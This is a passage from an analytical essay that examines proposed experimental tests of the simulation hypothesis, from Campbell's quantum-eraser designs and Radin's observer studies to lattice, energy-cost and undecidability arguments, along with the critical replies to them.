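The third design is a thought experiment that involves a human decision. Campbell and his co-authors start by making the first two half-silvered mirrors fully transparent, so that every idler goes to the eraser, and they expect fringes at D0. They expect the fringes to remain when they lengthen the idler's trip to about 60 seconds. They then add a manual switch that can turn the transparent mirrors into full reflectors, which would send every idler to D3 or D4 and record its path. If the experimenter leaves the switch off and looks at the data only after the idler has arrived, they again expect fringes.

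In the last step, the experimenter looks at each dot as soon as it appears and then has up to 30 seconds to decide how to set the switch. Light travels 18 million kilometres in a minute, about 47 times the distance to the Moon, so a real version would have to store the photon. The design also calls for only one pair in the apparatus at a time. At one pair a minute, a modest pattern of 1,000 dots would take nearly 17 hours.

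They list four possible outcomes for this step:

| Pattern at D0 | Reading by Campbell and co-authors | Standard quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Fringes when the switch is off, none when it is on | Contradictory, so impossible | Does not happen |
| Never any fringes | Strong sign of a simulation | Expected result |
| Always fringes | Paradox, since the path can be recorded as well | Does not happen |
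| Anything else | Discontinuity in the rendering | Does not happen |

Their argument against the first outcome is a good one. The experimenter picks a region *I* of the screen and follows a rule: record the path if the dot is inside *I*, and erase it if the dot is outside. Dots inside *I* must then follow the particle pattern, and dots outside it the interference pattern. The chances of landing inside and outside add up to

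δ(*I*) = P_particle(*I*) + P_wave(not *I*)

Every dot lands somewhere, so δ(*I*) must equal 1, but the experimenter can choose an *I* for which it does not. If an evenly lit screen shows full-contrast fringes, *I* can be the brighter half of each fringe. In the particle pattern, 50% of dots land in *I*. In the interference pattern, about 82% land in *I* and 18% outside it. δ(*I*) is then 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68, which leaves nearly a third of the photons unaccounted for. The pattern therefore cannot depend on a choice the experimenter makes after seeing the dot.

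The smallest possible value of δ(*I*) is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two patterns, which is the largest difference between the two patterns' probabilities for any one region. In the example, that distance is about 0.32. The paper mistakenly equates the minimum with the distance itself. This error is harmless because the condition it then uses, that δ(*I*) can be below 0.9 if the distance is above 0.1, is correct.

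This conclusion is consistent with quantum mechanics, which also predicts that the unsorted pattern at D0 does not depend on the switch even if the experimenter never looks. However, "On Testing the Simulation Theory" starts by assuming that D0 shows fringes in the earlier steps, when every idler goes to the eraser. Fankhauser analyses this arrangement, with the path-detecting mirrors removed, and finds that the D1 and D2 patterns still add up to a smooth one. Standard theory therefore predicts no fringes in the unsorted pattern at D0 at any stage, regardless of when the experimenter looks or what the switch does.

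Suppose someone runs the experiment and gets that ordinary result. D0 shows no fringes in the last step, which Campbell and his co-authors call "a strong indicator that this reality is simulated". They reason that the early look must have removed the fringes, because nothing else differs from the step before. But that step had no fringes either. They also state a stricter criterion for success, fringes in the earlier step and none in the last, which the ordinary result fails. Elsewhere, though, they count a failure of the earlier steps as a discontinuity in the rendering of reality. They call the experiment likely to succeed because they think it can produce only discontinuities or paradoxes. They do not count the result that quantum mechanics predicts as an ordinary one.

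Automating the switch would not help. Campbell and his co-authors say that a microprocessor could apply the rule, allowing a much shorter delay, but they would interpret a pattern without fringes as a sign that the simulation was reacting to the experimenter's intention. That interpretation also assumes there were fringes to begin with.

Running the first step alone, and stopping if the total at D0 shows no fringes, could repair the design, but it would then be much the same test as removing the coincidence counter. A more interesting repair would keep the early look and sort the dots by D1 and D2 afterwards. Quantum mechanics predicts that both sets of fringes will appear even if a person has seen every dot before its idler arrived. In the undergraduate experiment, delaying the erasure made no difference to the sorted fringes, but the delay came from a few metres of extra path or optical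 fibre and was far too short for anyone to look. Campbell and his co-authors do not say what sorting would reveal in their last step. If they predicted that an early look would destroy the sorted fringes, an experiment could test their theory against quantum mechanics.

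## Would a positive result show a simulation, and how do other tests compare?

If a laboratory unplugged its which-way detectors, checked the apparatus for faults, and saw an interference pattern where quantum mechanics predicts a particle pattern, the result would be direct evidence that quantum mechanics fails in this experiment. It would be much weaker evidence that conscious observers affect physical events. It would suggest that something computes reality only to someone who already accepted that reality is rendered when observed.

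### From fringes to a simulation

A failure of quantum mechanics would be a major discovery with or without the simulation hypothesis. If destroying a drive of which-way data restored the fringes, it would also allow faster-than-light messages. Someone in Sydney could signal to someone in London by either destroying or keeping a batch of drives. The quantum eraser doesn't allow this because its fringes appear only after the data are sorted. Relativity also gives no absolute order to two events when light from one couldn't reach the other, so "destroyed before anyone reads" would need a universal clock that physics doesn't have.

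The case for consciousness is weaker because the simplest designs vary only whether a device records the path. Under the authors' rule, if nothing is recorded, the fringes appear whether or not a person watches the slit detectors. Fringes in the unplugged-detector test would therefore suggest that durable records matter. Only the one-minute switch varies when a person looks, and that design relies on fringes in the unsorted data, which the eraser does not produce.

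The best-known rival explanation is the von Neumann–Wigner view that consciousness causes collapse. John von Neumann described measurement as a chain running from particle to instrument to observer, and Eugene Wigner later suggested that consciousness ends it. Closer To Truth's *Wigner–von Neumann’s Consciousness Collapse* calls the joint name misleading because von Neumann let the physicist choose where to cut the chain. A contributor to the Physics Forums thread *How To Experimentally Confirm the Wigner-Von Neumann Interpretation* argues that the view is viable only because it makes the same predictions as standard theory. Its supporters would have to amend it to explain Campbell's fringes, but the amended theory would not require reality to be a simulation.

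An unknown physical law could also explain a positive result, if it preserved the interference fringes until the path was recorded in some durable medium. Such a law would require neither a computer nor a mind. Another possible explanation is digital physics, in which the universe itself is the computer and nothing outside runs it. *On testing the simulation theory* mentions that alternative but sets it aside. It also limits its tests to the question of what causes the wave function to collapse, a more modest aim than its title suggests.

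Campbell and his co-authors argue that a simulation would also explain other puzzles. Entangled particles give correlated results however far apart they are, and no theory in which each particle carries its own instructions and nothing acts at a distance can reproduce all of those correlations. They say a simulation could do so easily, because changing two particles a light-year apart takes the computer no more work than changing two a metre apart. But such a computer could just as easily allow instant messages, which entanglement never allows. Quantum mechanics predicts both the correlations and the lack of messages, while the simulation account fits the correlations only after the fact and doesn't explain why instant messages are impossible.

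### Experiments on observers

Dean Radin, a parapsychologist, has tested directly whether attention affects interference. *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference* (Radin, 2025) describes a study in which 47 people with experience in focusing their attention each received a custom-made optical device. During some periods they observed a feedback signal based on the light in one part of an interference pattern, and during others they did not. The device recorded another part of the pattern that nobody observed. Radin wanted to know whether observing the signal would act like a weak measurement and reduce the interference.

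The combined data did not support any of the three hypotheses that Radin had registered in advance. But an exploratory analysis found that interference declined progressively while people watched, compared with the unobserved part of the pattern. The p-value, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance if there were no effect, was 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴. The same analysis found no such difference in periods without observation or in control runs with nobody present.

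A p-value that small makes luck an implausible explanation, but it doesn't rule out a physical disturbance caused by a person's presence at the device, and Radin discusses environmental influences. Advance registration also keeps researchers from choosing whichever analysis happens to work. The funder's report, *Psychophysical interactions in an optical diffraction system*, generously says that the results "partially supported" the hypothesis, even though the study's registered predictions failed. It cites the exploratory decline and a comparison in which magicians, who focused their attention outward, outperformed meditators, who focused inward (p = 0.008).

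Radin had reported positive results from earlier experiments in *Consciousness and the Double-Slit Interference Pattern*. In 2019 Jan Walleczek published a replication that found a statistically significant false positive in sham runs with no observer. Pallikari reanalysed Radin's 2012 results in *Did Attention Really Collapse the Photon Wavefunction?* and found that unequal timing of the two conditions and ordinary noise, such as small changes in laser power, could produce the reported difference between attention and inattention without any influence of consciousness.

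These experiments give little reason to think that observers matter. They do not test Campbell's rule, because Radin's participants had no which-way record to read or destroy.

### What a missing pattern would show

If the unplugged detectors produce a particle pattern, Campbell's prediction would appear to be wrong. His theory could still explain the result, because a system that hides from its players could show physicists the pattern they expect. Campbell and his co-authors also allow for the system to respond to what the experimenter intends.

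Campbell and his co-authors use a thought experiment about memory to argue that intention could affect the result. Suppose that a path record lasts only a few seconds, during which the experimenter can copy it to a hard drive. Suppose also that a permanent copy gives a particle pattern, while merely seeing the record gives an interference pattern. Dots in some region of the screen can belong only to the interference pattern, and the experimenter copies the record whenever, and only when, a dot lands there. Every dot in that region then has a permanent record, which should have prevented it from landing there. They conclude that either memory has the same effect as a hard drive, or the system adjusts the dots to the experimenter's intent, which they say would indicate that the system is conscious.

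The logic is sound, but it weakens Campbell and his coauthors' own proposal. Their prediction for a person watching the slit detectors requires human memory and hard drives to have different effects. That difference requires a system that anticipates the experimenter, and such a system could also anticipate the test.

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much this flexibility weakens the evidence. The odds on a hypothesis after a result equal the prior odds multiplied by the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true and divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For example, the prior odds might be 1 to 1,000 on Campbell's hypothesis against ordinary quantum mechanics, which makes a particle pattern practically certain.

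| Probability of a null result under Campbell's hypothesis | Odds after a null result | Odds after fringes, if faults alone cause them once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 to 1,111 | 1 to 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 100,000 | about even |

A null result hardly counts against a hypothesis that gives it a probability of 0.9, but it makes one that gives it 0.01 a hundred times less likely. The last column shows that the first hypothesis also gains about ten times less support if the fringes appear. Even those gains are too high, because the calculation leaves out every rival theory that predicts fringes. For the unplugged-detector design, Campbell and his co-authors state their prediction firmly enough to justify a figure near 0.01, but they would have to stand by it after the result came in.

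A careful null result would rule out the claim that fringes survive at a working detector whenever nobody records its output, at least for fringes strong enough to detect. If the team could detect a contrast of 1%, for example, the result would rule out any larger effect. A null result from the flash-drive test would likewise rule out the claim that destroying a record restores the pattern, within the same kind of limit. Neither result would affect Bostrom's hypothesis, which does not imply either effect, or Campbell's belief that consciousness is fundamental.

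Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, says that simulators who wanted to stay hidden could easily do so by avoiding anomalies, keeping them too small to notice, or editing the memory of anyone who saw one. Edge (2024), in *Testing the Simulation Hypothesis*, quotes the philosopher Preston Greene's warning that proving we live in a simulation could cause its creators to end it. Scott Alexander replied in *Don't Fear The Simulators* that beings capable of simulating a world would know about the planned experiments and could fake the results. If he is right, the experiments pose no such danger because they cannot reveal a simulation.

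### Is the hypothesis testable at all?

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks the simulation hypothesis is unscientific. Hossenfelder (2021) does not object to describing the universe as some kind of computation. But the hypothesis adds an intelligent being who wrote the code, and she had earlier complained that "the programmer did it" explains nothing (quoted in *Reversible Simulations*).

A more practical objection appears in a comment signed "Sabine", apparently Hossenfelder's, beneath a 2024 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Bostrom's argument needs a program that correctly answers any question its inhabitants ask without computing the rest of the universe. The commenter asks how such code could stay consistent, and suggests that anyone who knows should tell climate scientists, who could use it. Bostrom's answer is that superintelligent simulators could invent details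 as needed, fix inconsistencies, or go back to a saved point and run the world again. This doesn't explain how they would do it. It also makes a visible glitch less likely, so people who hope to find one can't easily rely on this defence.

In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson asks believers whether they expect any evidence. If they do, he wants to hear what it is, and if they don't, he offers to add the question to a list of worries as number 4,385. The philosopher David Chalmers, who was on a panel with Aaronson, replied that a question without empirical consequences can still be a good philosophical one. If we ran a simulation, its inhabitants would be living in one even if they could never find out. Aaronson conceded only that the question might be "pre-meaningful", meaning that someone still had to explain what it meant.

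Chalmers seems right that the claim could be true without being testable, but an experimenter needs a testable claim. Bostrom thinks evidence is possible in principle. For example, the simulators could open a window in front of us with a message saying that we are in a simulation. More realistically, if humanity approached technological maturity without meeting any great danger, that would weaken the idea that civilisations die out before reaching it, and so raise the odds that we are simulated. Bostrom doubts that any simple experiment could settle the matter soon. The 2017 proposal at least answers Aaronson's question by naming a pattern on a screen that anyone could look for.

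### A grid in the sky

Other physicists have looked for signs of the computer itself. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, start from simulations that physicists already run. These simulations calculate the strong nuclear force, which binds protons and neutrons, by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points, called a lattice, in a box a few femtometres wide (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres). Beane and colleagues suppose that our universe runs on a cubic lattice of the same kind, using the version of the method that needs the least computation.

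On a lattice, a particle's energy cannot rise much above a limit set by the spacing, and a finer lattice has a higher limit. Cosmic rays, particles that reach Earth from space, have energies up to about 10²⁰ electronvolts, so any lattice spacing must be no more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres. A much finer lattice remains possible, since the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect quantum gravity to matter, is tens of millions of times smaller than this bound. Precise measurements of the strength of electromagnetism gave a bound about 250 times weaker than the one from cosmic rays.

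The lattice would also make a particle travelling along an axis of the grid behave slightly differently from one travelling diagonally. If the grid sets the upper limit on cosmic-ray energies, the arrival directions of the most energetic rays should therefore show the symmetry of a cube. Physicists expect a limit near this energy even without a grid, because fast protons lose energy when they hit the microwave radiation that fills space. If the grid is much finer than the bound, those collisions would limit the protons' energy before the grid could, hiding its effect. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) still describes the directional effect as something to look for.

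A cubic pattern would be remarkable, but inferring a simulation from it has the same weakness as inferring one from fringes. Space might be a lattice without being simulated. Beane and colleagues call broken rotational symmetry a solid indicator of a grid "although not the only one", since a background field with a preferred direction would also break it. They also admit that all but the earliest simulations would probably use better methods that hide most of the signs. Bostrom makes the same criticism and adds that a uniform grid across the observable universe would waste a huge amount of computation.

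Campbell and his co-authors reject the fixed grid for a similar reason. In their version, the computing power needed depends on the number of players and how much detail each one sees. A cubic grid pattern in the cosmic rays would therefore suggest a kind of simulation they do not believe in.

### How much energy would it take?

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) asks whether anyone could have enough energy to run a simulation. He combines a limit on how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold with the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. That minimum depends on temperature and is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the present temperature of deep space. Multiplying the number of bits by the energy per bit gives the energy needed just to set up the simulation.

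| What the simulators compute | Information (bits) | Minimum energy (joules) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, down to the Planck length | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ | The universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷¹ joules |
| Earth, down to the Planck length | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² | Roughly the mass of a globular star cluster turned into energy |
| Earth at low resolution | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ | The Sun's output for two minutes |

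Vazza sets the low resolution at about 10⁻²³ metres, the wavelength of the most energetic neutrinos so far detected. Neutrinos pass right through the planet, so Vazza argues that the simulation needs this resolution everywhere inside it. An advanced civilisation might find the energy for that, but the running time would defeat it. Following such a neutrino takes more than 10³¹ time steps per simulated second. Even a black hole working as the fastest possible computer would need between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds to get through them, or roughly 1.3 million to 100 million years. (Vazza converts the lower figure to 14 million years, which is ten times too long.)

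The calculation assumes that the simulators live under our physics. Vazza relaxed this assumption by generating a million imaginary universes with different values for constants such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity. Some could run the low-resolution Earth simulation in real time, though their constants differed from ours by orders of magnitude. Vazza says no test is possible if the simulators' universe has altogether different laws, just as a conscious character in Pac-Man could never work out that gravity exists.

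Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's article in the same journal, Frontiers in Physics. In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, written for general readers, they argue that a simulation has to produce convincing experiences and can leave out the inside of the Earth while nobody is probing it. They quote Campbell's remark that "Dots of light are cheap." They also point out that the simulators' physics may differ from ours, which Vazza had acknowledged. Bostrom likewise says that critiques that assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point". Vazza (2026) replied on social media, "I stand by my take", and said the article had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

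Vazza has made a strong case against a complete, continuously running copy of Earth in a universe like ours, but his calculation doesn't cover a simulation that computes a neutrino only when a detector catches one. The appeal to different physics helps Campbell less. If we know nothing about the simulators' resources, we have no reason to think that they need to save computation, which Campbell's predictions require.

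In 2017, Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed that a standard method for simulating quantum systems on classical computers becomes too inefficient to be practical in certain cases. Some news outlets reported this as proof that we don't live in a simulation. Bostrom replied that the simulators could use quantum computers, or fake the results without calculating all the physics.

### The argument from undecidability

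In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), the physicists Faizal, Krauss and colleagues claim to rule out every simulation by logic alone. They draw on theorems by Kurt Gödel and others about the limits of formal systems. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, leaves some true statements unprovable. They argue that an algorithmic theory of physics would have the same kind of gap, so a full account of the universe must include something non-algorithmic. They say any simulation would be an algorithm, so the universe cannot be a simulation.

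The main objection is that running a program does not require proving everything about it. Redden (2025) draws this distinction in a direct reply, *Provability vs. Execution*, and *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* makes the same case. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, is an example. No algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will die out, but a laptop can run any finite pattern one step at a time. An inhabitant of that grid would live in a simulation even though some questions about it were undecidable.

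For their argument to work, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process that no algorithm can carry out, which is a much stronger requirement than an unprovable truth. Even that might not be enough, because a larger universe with uncomputable physics of its own might be able to simulate ours. Aaronson had already raised this possibility in 2024, in response to Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory of consciousness.
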